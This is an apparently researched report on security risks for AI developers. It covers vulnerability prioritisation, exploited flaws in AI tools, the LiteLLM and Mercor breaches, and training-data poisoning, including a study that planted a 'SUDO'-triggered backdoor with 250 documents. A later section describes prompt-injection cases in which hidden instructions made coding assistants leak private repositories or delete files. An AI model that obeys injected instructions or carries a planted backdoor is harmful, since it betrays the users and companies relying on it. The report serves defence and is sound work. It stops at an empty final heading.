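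The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers somewhere will try to exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days. A machine-learning model recalculates this probability daily from evidence such as published attack code and recorded attacks. The Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog lists flaws that attackers have already used. CISA established it in 2021, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

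Severity and likelihood can put the same two flaws in opposite orders, as in this invented pair:

| | Flaw in a video library | Flaw in a code editor |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS severity | 9.8 | 7.1 |
| EPSS, next 30 days | 0.2% | 40% |
| Place by severity | First | Second |
| Place by likelihood | Second | First |

Attackers are 200 times as likely to exploit the editor. Fixing the library first makes sense only if an attack through it would do more than 200 times as much damage. That could be true if the library runs on the server that holds the company's signing keys and the editor is on one intern's laptop. Neither score includes where the software runs, so the company has to add that information. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, likewise recommends combining evidence of exploitation with the machine's exposure and its importance to the business.

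EPSS is probably less reliable for AI tools than for ordinary web servers, because fewer sensors can record attacks on AI tools.

A June directive from CISA (2026) makes federal agencies rank flaws by four facts: whether the machine is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in KEV, whether attackers can automate the attack, and how much control it gives them. Tenable, a company that sells vulnerability scanners, explains that the 16 possible combinations lead to five deadlines. The shortest is three days, for a flaw that is in KEV and gives total control, even if the machine isn't exposed to the internet. Applying that deadline to unexposed machines suits developers' laptops, which rarely accept outside connections but open web pages and strangers' projects all day. Agencies must also check whether an attacker got in before the patch, because patching doesn't remove an attacker who is already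 inside.

### Flaws in AI tools

Ray, a program that spreads AI jobs over many machines, has one of the longest records of attacks. Anyone who could reach its job interface could submit a job that ran any command. Researchers published this as CVE-2023-48022 in November 2023, with a severity of 9.8 out of 10. Anyscale, the company behind Ray, disputed that it was a flaw, because its documentation told users to keep Ray on a closed network. Some scanners left out the disputed entry. In March 2024, Oligo Security reported that attackers had been exploiting the open interface for at least seven months. The attackers had installed cryptocurrency miners on clusters where they could also reach passwords, cloud keys and models.

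Developers who ran Ray on a laptop could be attacked even on a closed network. In November 2025, Ray's developers disclosed a flaw, CVE-2025-62593, that an attacker could exploit if someone running Ray opened a malicious page in Firefox or Safari. The attacker first pointed the page's address at their own server and then at the laptop, so the browser passed the page's commands to Ray. Version 2.52 fixed the flaw.

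MLflow, a widely used experiment tracker, had a flaw (CVE-2023-1177) that let anyone who could reach the server read any file the server could read, including private keys. Its developers fixed it in March 2023. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) lists MLflow and Ray among the AI products that attackers exploited in the first half of 2026, but does not specify which flaws the attackers used.

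AI code editors add flaws of their own. In August 2025 the security company Check Point disclosed a flaw in one such editor, Cursor (CVE-2025-54136). Cursor required approval the first time a shared project tried to start an outside tool, but not if the command later changed. Someone with write access to the project could get a harmless command approved, then replace it with a malicious one that ran on a colleague's machine each time the colleague opened the project. Cursor had released a fix a week earlier, and Check Point reported no attacks.

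Attackers exploited two 2026 flaws in Langflow, a tool for building AI workflows. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) describes them stealing credentials, probably for services such as OpenAI and Claude, installing cryptocurrency miners and trying to reach other machines. Neither flaw was in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog. VulnCheck, the security company Garrity works for, saw attackers use 61 of the flaws first exploited in that half-year against its decoy machines, and CISA had listed only 12 of those 61. A company that waits for a KEV entry before hurrying to fix a flaw will therefore often be late, particularly with AI tools.

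### How much time there is

Garrity examined 495 flaws that VulnCheck added to its own list of exploited flaws in the first half of 2026. The median time from a CVE's publication to known exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. Attackers had exploited 23 percent of the flaws by the day of publication and another 15 percent within the following month.

Tenable (2026) cites Verizon's annual breach report, in which the median time companies took to patch a flaw rose from 32 days to 43. A company that takes 43 days patches too late for nearly two in five of the flaws on VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws. But most flaws never get onto such a list. The number of newly exploited flaws was 1.4 percent of the number of CVEs published in the same period.

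The shorter median seems to come mostly from flaws that attackers start exploiting later, not from faster attacks in the first few weeks. About 200 flaws were exploited within 31 days of publication, roughly as many as in earlier years, and the share exploited by the day of publication fell from 29 percent.

*The find-fix asymmetry* (xm4ch1ne, 2026) cites more alarming figures from Mandiant. The average time from a patch's release to the first exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to an estimated minus 7 days in 2025. A negative number means that exploitation began before the patch was released. A few flaws that attackers used secretly for months can pull the average below zero, even if attackers took weeks to start on most of the others. Faster patching cannot prevent those early attacks, but hardening may limit them.

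### What AI discovery has changed

AI tools have greatly increased the number of reported flaws. Google counted 5,045 disclosures in January 2026 and 10,740 in August (Greig, 2026, *Google*). By November 13, VulnCheck had counted 100,222 for the year. Another count, CVE.ICU, was at 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025 (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of what the company is seeing to AI. His claim is hard to verify because people who find flaws don't have to name their tools. Garrity could link only 1,061 flaws to AI-assisted discovery.

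In Garrity's data, the number of published flaws rose 45 percent from one half-year to the next, while the number of exploited flaws rose 10 percent. Attackers had used 14 of the 1,061 AI-found flaws, or 1.3 percent, about the same share as for flaws in general. Google, however, counted 141 flaws disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, a monthly rate about two-thirds higher. Google also found that AI-discovered flaws are more likely to let an attacker run code remotely (Kovacs, 2026, *Google*).

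AI can also shorten the time between a fix and an attack. Attackers compare the software before and after a patch to find the flaw it fixed, and Google's researchers think they may increasingly be using language models for this. In February 2026, a flaw that an AI agent had found in BeyondTrust's remote-access software became public. Google saw one group exploiting it within four days and five more within a week. In November, attackers exploited a critical flaw that Anthropic's scanner had found in Drupal, a system for running websites. CISA gave federal agencies three days to patch it (Kovacs, 2026, *Drupal Flaw Found by Anthropic Scanner Exploited in Attacks*).

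Open-source maintainers can't write fixes as quickly as AI finds flaws. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives companies and open-source projects a powerful model to search for flaws. By early November, Anthropic had recorded 37,966 findings and marked 217 as fixed, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The maintainers of curl, a common tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities. These figures understate the project's usefulness because they cover only open-source software. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that they leave out any flaws Microsoft, Cisco and other partners find and quietly fix in their own products.

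The pressure may be easing. Linus Torvalds, who leads development of the Linux kernel, saw signs in November that the flood of AI-prompted patches had peaked, according to Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*

### Patching at once or waiting

Hurried updates can break things. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that banks and the National Security Agency blamed rushed fixes for a series of American outages in November 2026. The evidence for this explanation is thin. Officials blamed a nationwide halt to flights on cable work, and Apple blamed an internal update (ABC News, *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities*, 2026). The head of research at the outage tracker Downdetector saw "a bit of a coincidence"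 (Gioino, *‘The whole internet screams at once’*, 2026). Companies can limit the damage from a bad update by installing it on a few percent of laptops first and on the rest a day later.

Updates to operating systems and browsers come directly from their vendors, so they don't need a waiting period to guard against malicious packages. Choosing between installing an update immediately and waiting is hardest for packages from public registries such as npm, where a new version may be an urgent fix or an attack.

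A rough calculation shows when waiting makes sense. In the earlier example of a company that brings in 5,000 new package versions a month, one is malicious, so installing a given version at once carries a risk of about 0.02 percent. Suppose the new version fixes a flaw with an EPSS of 3 percent. If attacks are equally likely on each of the 30 days, the chance that they start during a seven-day wait is

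1 − (1 − 0.03)^(7/30) = 0.007, or 0.7 percent.

EPSS covers attacks anywhere in the world. If this company has a 1 in 100 chance of being an early victim, waiting carries a risk of 0.007 percent, about a third of the risk of installing at once. For a flaw with an EPSS of 60 percent, the same calculation gives a risk of 0.19 percent, almost ten times the risk of installing at once. The two risks are equal at an EPSS of about 8 percent.

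The 1 in 100 figure is a guess, and the calculation assumes that both kinds of attack do equal damage and that waiting a week removes all malicious versions. A company with Ray open to the internet should use a much higher figure than one that runs it on a closed network. But most flaws have a low EPSS score, so most fixes can probably wait. A company needs exceptions only for the few dangerous flaws.

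Dependabot, GitHub's update tool, makes broader exceptions, applying its cool-down only to routine updates. When GitHub's database of security advisories lists a flaw in a package that a project uses, Dependabot can propose the fixed version immediately. The exception depends on the advisory rather than the release notes, where an attacker could easily write "urgent security fix". Package managers generally need a person to add the exception, so a company should have someone who can do that within hours.

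An exception should cover one exact version. Suppose an advisory names 2.4.1 as the fix, and an attacker who has stolen the maintainer's key publishes a malicious 2.4.2 an hour later. A rule that exempts the whole package and takes the newest version will install the malware.

Companies can also shorten the wait instead of removing it. A one-day delay would have stopped many of the recent package attacks, and it would still have allowed companies to install BeyondTrust's fix before the first attacks that Google saw on its software. A company could reasonably install fixes immediately for flaws under attack, after a day for other serious flaws, and after the full week for everything else.

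An attacker who controls a project's release pipeline, as at TanStack, can still add malware to a genuine fix, which the exception then delivers to everyone immediately. Reading the changes helps, because a security fix is often only a few lines long. Maintainers also sometimes fix a flaw without publishing an advisory. The exception doesn't apply then, so the company waits the full week while attackers compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. AI is making that comparison easier. If staff learn of such a flaw during the wait, they can switch off the affected feature or block access to it until they install the fix.

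## How does a compromised machine lead to training data?

Malware or an unpatched flaw can give an attacker control of a developer's laptop, but the training data is usually stored elsewhere. The attacker also needs a credential for the company's storage system, and then has to find the data there. The credential's permissions determine whether the attacker can only copy the data or also change it.

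### From a stolen credential to the data

If malware copies a cloud-storage token from a data engineer's laptop, the attacker can use it from any computer unless the company restricts where it works. Anyone with the token can look up which account it belongs to and usually which storage folders that account can see. Folder names such as "code-mix-12" and "reward-tests" make the contents easy to guess. If the token has no permission to list folders, the attacker has to know a folder's exact name.

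An attacker with a repository credential can read the training configurations, which give the location of each dataset and sometimes contain a storage key. The attacker can therefore learn where the data is and who maintains it before accessing any of it.

Malware can also steal a browser session for a labelling tool, a web program where people rate, correct or write examples for a model. A labeller usually sees one task at a time, so copying a whole dataset through that account would be slow and conspicuous, but a project manager's account can often export the data directly.

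Cloud storage services treat listing, reading, writing and deleting as separate permissions. An attacker with write permission can replace a file without changing its name. Some accounts can only write, such as one that a supplier uses to deliver finished data. An attacker who steals that account could tamper with a dataset without being able to see the rest of it. Companies often give engineers access to whole folders, including write permission, because it saves time when something breaks. An attacker who steals a credential from an engineer's laptop can then tamper with the data, even if the engineer only ever reads it.

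### The poisoned LiteLLM releases of March 2026

An attack in March 2026 followed this chain as far as theft, reaching the data through a supplier. It began when attackers compromised Trivy, a popular program that scans software for known flaws. LiteLLM's build pipeline ran Trivy without specifying which version to use, so it fetched and ran a malicious copy.

That copy of the scanner could read LiteLLM's publishing keys, although it didn't need them. According to *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), all the steps in the pipeline shared one environment, and every step could access the permanent keys for publishing releases.

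LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the malicious releases, versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, began appearing at 10:39 UTC on March 24. The attackers apparently uploaded them straight to the Python package index, bypassing LiteLLM's pipeline. The index quarantined them after about 40 minutes. In version 1.82.7, the malware ran when a program loaded LiteLLM's server code. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python runs every time it starts, so the malware ran even when no program was using LiteLLM.

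The malware collected cloud credentials, login keys, database passwords and any secrets in a machine's settings. It encrypted them and sent them to a server whose address imitated LiteLLM's. Many victims had never chosen to install LiteLLM, because other AI tools include it as a component. People who ran the company's official container were safe because its component versions were fixed. LiteLLM told everyone who had installed either version to treat every credential on the machine as stolen.

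### What the attackers took from Mercor

Mercor, a San Francisco start-up, was among the companies that installed a malicious version. Mercor recruits engineers, lawyers, doctors and other experts to write and judge examples used to train AI models. Its customers have included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, so one break-in could expose what several rivals are trying to teach their models.

Mercor confirmed the breach at the start of April and described itself as "one of thousands of companies" affected by the LiteLLM attack (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) called Mercor the first organisation to publicly acknowledge being a victim of TeamPCP's wider campaign.

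On June 25, Mercor gave more detail in its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to affected experts. It said that an intruder had access to some of its systems between March 24 and 30 and had downloaded data. The letter is the best source for the dates. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) and the first lawsuit against Mercor both date the malicious releases to March 27, but LiteLLM's own record shows that the package index removed them on March 24.

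Forty minutes of exposure led to as much as six days of access. Mercor says it detected and blocked the activity quickly. But by March 25 LiteLLM was already publishing scripts to help companies check whether they had installed the malicious versions. If Mercor had replaced every exposed credential that day, the intruder would probably have lost access much sooner.

How much the intruder took is less certain. Lapsus$, an extortion gang that researchers think has been working with TeamPCP, claimed about four terabytes. The Next Web breaks this down into 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and roughly three terabytes of interview recordings and identity documents. Smalley mentions only "hundreds of gigabytes" in *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*. The gang published samples that appeared to include Slack messages, internal tickets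 and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. The samples suggest that the gang had real access, but they don't establish the total, which Mercor has not confirmed.

In a public statement, also from June 25, Mercor (2026) said the breach affected sensitive information about "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts, and no employee data. The first lawsuit, filed on April 1, refers to more than 40,000 people, which is compatible with Mercor's description because 40,000 is 0.8 percent of five million. Hausfeld's *Mercor Data Breach*, a page by a law firm involved in a later class action, warns that people who only applied for work through Mercor may also be affected.

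For AI companies, the more important question is whether the thieves obtained training data or the instructions behind it. Such instructions can reveal which skills a company is working on and how it grades answers, which a rival could use. Nolan mentions unconfirmed reports that customers' datasets and details of secret projects were exposed. Mercor says the effect on customer information was very limited because, for many customers, the experts work on the customer's own platform, but a very limited effect could still include the exposure of one valuable document. Mercor also says it gave each customer separate findings, which outsiders haven't seen.

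Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely while it investigated, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026), which credits the magazine WIRED for the news. Meta did not comment publicly. OpenAI, another customer, continued its projects but investigated whether its proprietary training data had been exposed.

Accounts differ on how the breach affected Mercor's customers. Mercor said in June that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it. Two weeks later, the headline of *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) said that Mercor had lost Meta as a customer because of the breach. Both could be true if Mercor does not count Meta among the frontier labs. The breach does not seem to have done lasting damage to the business, since Mercor was by then discussing a valuation of $20 billion, twice its value before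 the attack.

### Did the breach help outsiders reach an unreleased model?

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it released only to selected organisations because the model was so good at finding security flaws. A small group in a private online forum was using it the same day. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that one member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group allegedly used this person's credentials and details from the Mercor breach to find the model.

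Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing*, gives a similar account, in which the stolen material revealed Anthropic's past practices and so helped the group guess the model's location. Both articles rely on the same Bloomberg report, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first. Bloomberg cited one person familiar with the matter and supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration. A demonstration can prove that the group had access to the model, but not how the group found it.

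Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's environment. It said it had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the supplier or affected its own systems, and it did not mention Mercor. The access is therefore well supported, but the link to Mercor, though plausible, comes from a single anonymous source. Even by that source's account, the group used the Mercor material only to find the model and gained access with the contractor's credentials. The group used the model through the ordinary interface, and neither article reports that the group copied the weights.

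### How few poisoned documents can be enough

An intruder who spent six days inside a data supplier might also have changed some data, if the stolen credentials allowed it. Mercor doesn't mention checking for this in either of its June statements. An experiment published in October 2025 shows that such a check would matter even if the intruder had changed very little.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested how much poisoned data an attacker needs to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a model's input contains a particular trigger. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they learn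 from more text.

The team used the word "SUDO" in angle brackets as the main trigger. Each poisoned document started with a short passage of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred randomly chosen tokens. (Tokens here are the words and word fragments that a model reads, not access tokens.) A model that learned the pattern would write normally until it encountered the trigger, and then produce gibberish.

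The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, mixing in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, and repeated each run with different random starting points. The backdoor did not work reliably with 100 documents, but it worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest model was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. Dividing this by the size of each training set gives the share that was poisoned:

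| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Poisoned share |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

For the largest model, that is about one token in 620,000. If the attacker had needed the same percentage as for the smallest model, the largest would have required about 5,400 documents instead of 250.

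Companies can't assume that these numbers apply to their own models. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 60 times the largest dataset in the experiment, and nobody has shown that 250 documents would be enough at that scale. It is also easy to teach a model to produce gibberish, and easy to notice when it does. A backdoor that makes a model write subtly insecure code would be more useful to an attacker and probably harder to plant.

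After the first stage of training, companies train a model further to make it a helpful assistant, which may weaken a backdoor. Yiming Zhang, Javier Rando and colleagues tested this in 2024 with a much higher share of poisoned data, 0.1 percent. Three of their four kinds of attack still had a measurable effect after this further training, but the one that tried to make the model obey harmful requests did not.

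An attacker can avoid that problem by poisoning the later stage of training, called fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues found that there too, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than the amount of clean data. Fine-tuning uses far smaller datasets, and much of the data comes from experts like those Mercor recruits. In a set of 20,000 examples, 250 poisoned ones would be 1.25 percent. A reviewer could find that larger share more easily, but an attacker needs write access to only one dataset.

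Anyone can publish 250 web pages to try to poison a model, but they can't know whether a company will collect the pages or whether its filters will remove them. An attacker who breaks into the laptop of an engineer with write permission to the training data can add the documents after filtering and check that they are still there. The experiment started with the poisoned documents already in the training set, and a compromised developer account is one of the few ways to be sure they get there.

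### Where a developer's credentials allow changes

Training data goes through several steps before a model is trained on it, and different people can change the data at each step, so an attacker needs access to only one step to tamper with it.

| Point of change | Credential needed | Example of tampering | What a reviewer might see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data | Storage token with write access | Adding 250 documents to a collection of web pages | A slightly larger folder |
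| Filtering code | Repository credential | Exempting one website from the quality filter | A short, plausible code change |
| Labels | Session in the labelling tool | Marking insecure programs as secure | What looks like ordinary disagreement between labellers |
| Reward data | Storage token or labelling session | Swapping the better and worse answers on one topic | Slightly inconsistent ratings |
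| Dataset pointer | Access to the dataset catalogue | Making the name "code-mix-12" lead to another folder | No change in the configuration or the original data |

Reward data is the set of tests, model answers and human ratings that determine which behaviour training encourages. A dataset pointer is a catalogue entry that maps a short name to a storage location.

Filtering code deserves more protection than it usually gets. A filter runs over the whole dataset under its own account, which must be able to write the result. Anyone who can change the filter can therefore change the data, even if their own account can only read it. An attacker could also make the filter discard every document about a certain software flaw, so that the model learns less about the flaw and the dataset contains no suspicious text.

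### What a hash can prove

A training job can check that nobody has changed a dataset by comparing its hash with a recorded one. SHA-256, which LiteLLM used to check its old releases, produces a 256-bit hash for a file of any size. Changing a single character in the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

A large dataset may consist of 100,000 files. The company computes a hash for each file and lists the hashes in a separate file called a manifest. It then computes a hash of the manifest, and this single hash covers the entire dataset. If an attacker adds poisoned documents to one of the files, that file's hash no longer matches the one in the manifest.

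An attacker with write access to the storage could alter the file and then edit the manifest to match. Signing the manifest prevents this if the training job accepts only signed manifests and the attacker can't reach the signing key. A separate signing service can hold the key and require a second person's approval for each new version.

Hashes and a signed manifest show only that the data has not changed since somebody computed the hashes. Suppose a supplier finishes 40,000 examples on Monday and an attacker alters 250 of them on Tuesday. On Wednesday the AI company receives the set, computes its hashes and signs the manifest. When the training job checks the files a month later, they all match, because the company computed the hashes after the attack. If the supplier had computed the hashes on Monday and sent them by a separate route, the company could have checked the files against them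 on Wednesday and detected the changes.

Companies should therefore compute hashes as early as possible, ideally where the data originates. Even that doesn't help if an attacker is already inside the labelling tool while the experts are working. Software signatures have the same limit, as LiteLLM's validly signed malware showed in October 2026.

A company needs more than hashes to determine whether its releases are clean. After the March attack, LiteLLM's staff searched each earlier release for traces of the known malware and compared its contents with the source code it should have come from. These checks gave evidence that the releases were clean. LiteLLM also published a hash of each release so that users could confirm they had the same files its staff had examined.

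A company can make a similar comparison for filtered data. It keeps a protected copy of the raw data, filters it again with the reviewed code on a separate machine, and checks that the result has the same hash as the dataset in use. This is usually much easier than reproducing a training run, although filters that use an AI model to score documents may give slightly different results on borderline cases. The comparison would expose anything an attacker inserted after filtering, but nothing already in the raw data.

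Hashes also raise false alarms when data changes for innocent reasons. Some public image datasets are only lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the pictures separately. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that for $60 an attacker could have bought enough expired web domains to control 0.01 percent of the images in one such dataset. Checking each picture against a hash stored with its address would reveal substitutions, but it would also reject every picture that a website had merely resized, so the user would lose some good data.

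### Append-only storage and separate write permissions

In append-only storage, users can add new files but can't overwrite or delete existing ones until a set date. Large cloud providers offer this as a lock, which on the strictest setting even administrators can't remove early. An attacker who tries to replace a file creates a new version beside the old one, so the company can see what changed and restore the earlier version.

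The lock doesn't stop anyone from adding a poisoned file or changing a pointer so that jobs read the new version. It works best with a signed manifest that lists the exact versions each job should use. The company also has to pay to store every old copy. If someone has a legal right to have personal information erased, the company may be unable to comply until the lock expires. Locking raw data for a short time and keeping manifests and logs for longer reduces this problem, because manifests and logs contain little personal information.

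Old versions also make human inspection far more useful. Imagine that 250 poisoned documents are somewhere in a dataset of 260 million. If reviewers read 10,000 documents chosen at random, the chance that they see even one poisoned document is

1 − (1 − 250/260,000,000)^10,000 = 0.0096, or about 1 percent.

To have a 95 percent chance, they would need to read about three million. But suppose that the attacker's documents arrived in an update of 10,000, and the company can list exactly which documents the update added. A random sample of 200 from that list contains at least one poisoned document with a probability of

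1 − (1 − 250/10,000)^200 = 0.994, or about 99 percent.

Reviewers still have to recognise the document when they see it. They would notice several hundred random words, but perhaps not a well-written programming example with one subtle security flaw. A patient attacker could also spread the documents over many updates.

Separate write permissions make it harder for an attacker with a credential stolen from a laptop to change training data. The program that collects web pages can write only to the raw folder. The filter can read the raw folder and write to the filtered one, and training jobs can only read. Engineers' personal accounts can read the data they need but can't write to any approved dataset. To change one, an engineer submits a request, a second person approves it, and an automated account makes the change.

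Malware on an engineer's laptop could then still steal data but not directly poison an approved dataset. The engineer also couldn't fix a broken file by hand just before a training run. Just-in-time access can cover such emergencies, if someone compares the new version with the old one the next day.

Labelling tools need a different approach because labellers need write access. A company can have several people label the same example, so that an attacker with one session can't decide the label alone. It can also mix in examples with known answers to check each account's accuracy. These should look like all the others, so that an attacker can't recognise them and answer only those correctly. A daily limit on how many labels one account can change would stop an attacker with a manager's stolen session from rewriting a whole project in an afternoon.

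### Why a poisoned model might go unnoticed

The public accounts of the attacks on two OpenAI laptops, Grafana Labs, LiteLLM and Mercor describe stolen credentials, code or personal information, but none describes poisoned data in a released model. ByteDance said the intern's alleged sabotage did not affect its large language models.

This may mean such poisoning is rare. Groups like TeamPCP and Lapsus$ make money by selling data and demanding ransoms, and planting a backdoor in someone else's model wouldn't earn them money quickly. States probably have the best reasons to plant one. They can wait months for a model to be released and would want to keep the backdoor secret.

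A case could also easily go undetected. A backdoored model behaves normally until someone enters the trigger, so ordinary tests won't reveal the backdoor. If the model does misbehave, the company may take this for one of the many odd mistakes models make. Investigators would have to trace the behaviour to a few hundred documents among hundreds of millions, and then trace those documents to a laptop compromised perhaps a year earlier. By then the company may have wiped the laptop and deleted the access logs.

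Theft of training data is more likely to become public than tampering, because thieves advertise stolen data and the law often requires companies to tell people whose personal information was taken. Mercor's letter to its experts was such a notice. Changing a training example exposes no personal information, so it would not normally require one. To be able to investigate later, a company should keep its signed manifests and the records of who changed each dataset for as long as anyone uses the models trained on it.

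## What changes when AI agents write the code?

Most code controls assume that one person writes a change and another reads it. At some AI companies, people no longer write most of the changes. Anthropic disclosed in its stock-market filing of October 2026 that its model Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the code contributed to its codebase in September, and that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) reported the 90 percent figure, and 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese financial site's item on the amended filing, gives both.

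These figures measure the volume of code. Agents easily produce long tests and routine code, so 45 times as much code does not mean 45 times as much work. By another of Anthropic's measures, Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026).

### What an agent can reach

A coding agent is an AI system that reads, writes and runs code. When a developer starts one on a laptop, it normally runs under the developer's account, so it can open the source code, notes in other folders and saved tokens. It can also use command-line tools already logged in to GitHub or a cloud provider. Those services receive the developer's token, so their logs record the agent's actions as the developer's. After an incident, investigators may not be able to tell whether the developer or the agent deleted a branch.

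Many agents ask for approval before they run a command. Developers can approve whole groups of commands in advance or turn the requests off, and those who get many requests a day have good reason to. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93 percent of these requests. Most requests are harmless, so this doesn't prove carelessness, but a developer who has just approved many in a row is unlikely to read the next one closely.

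### Instructions hidden in text

A language model receives the developer's request, the files it opens and the web pages it visits as one stream of text. Companies label the parts and train their models to prioritise the developer's words, but nothing enforces this the way an operating system enforces file permissions. In a prompt injection, an attacker places an instruction in text that the agent will read, and the model follows it as if the developer had given it. *사상 최대 8조4000억 무단 인출, AI 사용했을까* (이, 2026), a newspaper column by a South Korean lawyer, gives the example of an assistant summarising a business partner's document that contains a hidden instruction to send the customer list to an outside address.

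Virus scanners don't help much here, because the attack is an ordinary sentence and the developer doesn't have to install anything. The sentence can be in a bug report, a code comment or a package's documentation. It may work once and fail the next time, since a model's responses vary, but the attacker can try again with almost no effort.

In 2025 Omer Mayraz of Legit Security demonstrated an attack called CamoLeak on GitHub's Copilot Chat, an assistant that answers questions about code. He hid instructions in a proposed change. When a developer asked about the change, the assistant used the developer's permissions to search private repositories that an attacker's own account could not have opened, and leaked what it found. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that the attack extracted cloud keys and details of undisclosed vulnerabilities. The data left through requests for images, so GitHub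 stopped displaying images in the chat.

Coding agents create a risk of sabotage as well as theft. In July 2025 someone used a GitHub token with overly broad permissions to insert an instruction to delete the user's files and cloud resources into an official release of Amazon's coding assistant. Amazon replaced the release and said that an error in the inserted code had stopped it from running.

An attack on Cline, an open-source coding agent, reached users in February 2026. Cline had set up an AI system to sort bug reports, which anyone could file on GitHub, and the system could run commands in Cline's build service. The researcher Adnan Khan showed that an attacker could take control of the system with just the title of a bug report. The attacker could then use a shared cache, much like the one at TanStack, to reach the keys for publishing Cline's releases. Cline removed the system after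 Khan published his findings, but one exposed key still worked. Eight days later someone published an unauthorised version that installed another AI agent on users' machines. Users downloaded it about 4,000 times in the eight hours before Cline withdrew it. Cline has since switched to short-lived publishing tokens.

Each of these fixes closed one route of attack, but none makes a model reliably ignore instructions in the material it reads. A company therefore has to assume that some injections will succeed.

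An attacker can also influence a coding tool before anyone uses it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which researchers planted files in the training data of code-completion tools. The tools then suggested weak encryption in chosen situations, while their overall accuracy stayed the same.

### Internal search and compartments

AI tools can also leak secrets when nobody is attacking. In RAND's hypothetical company, a researcher needs to know how another team's secret training recipe depends on the data. At ISL2, her manager asks that team for a summary. If she instead asked an AI assistant that searches an index of every team's documents, it might quote the recipe itself.

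Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe such an assistant as an intermediary with broader permissions than any individual user. Security practitioners at leading AI companies told them this was a growing concern. The evidence for accidental leaks between teams is mostly expert opinion, since neither of the two examples they cite, CamoLeak and the 2021 experiment, was a leak of this kind. The risk is still worth taking seriously because the mechanism is simple.

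The obvious remedy is to check the user's permissions for each document before the assistant reads it. This stops the assistant from quoting a file the researcher could not have opened herself. It does not protect files she was never meant to open but can, such as a design document someone shared with the whole company three years ago. Previously, she would have had to know the document existed in order to look for it. Good search removes that accidental protection, so a company should clean up old permissions before it introduces an assistant.

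Permission checks also fail if the company has trained the assistant on the documents, because the model's weights don't record who may read what. For ISL2 and above, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want someone to review any use of sensitive insights as training data, and want the resulting models to stay within the same security boundary.

A harder problem is that an assistant can combine pieces of information that are harmless separately. One document may give the learning rate, another the data mixture and a third the reason for both. A researcher with access to all three can get the whole recipe by asking one question. Alfozan allegedly gathered information in a similar way, by asking about rooms and calendars. A company can log questions and look for people collecting material on many projects, but new employees also do this when they are learning about the company.

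The size of a codebase used to offer some protection too. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that larger and more complex innovations, such as a training pipeline with tens of thousands of lines of code, are harder to steal. Copying that much code was never difficult, but understanding it took time. A person who reads 1,000 lines an hour would need 10,000 hours, or about five working years, to read a shared repository of 10 million lines. An agent would have to read 100 million tokens, assuming ten tokens a line. At $3 per million tokens, that would cost $300, which is within the budget of RAND's weakest class of attacker. The agent will miss things, but a thief can ask it again.

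ISL4 bars developers who work on sensitive insights from using AI coding assistants that run on an outside company's systems. This keeps the provider, and anyone who breaks into the provider, from seeing the code. The ban is less of a burden for a company that builds its own models, because it can run an assistant on its own servers. But an internal assistant with access to every repository can still carry information between compartments, so the company also has to limit what the assistant can read.

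### The Binance theft

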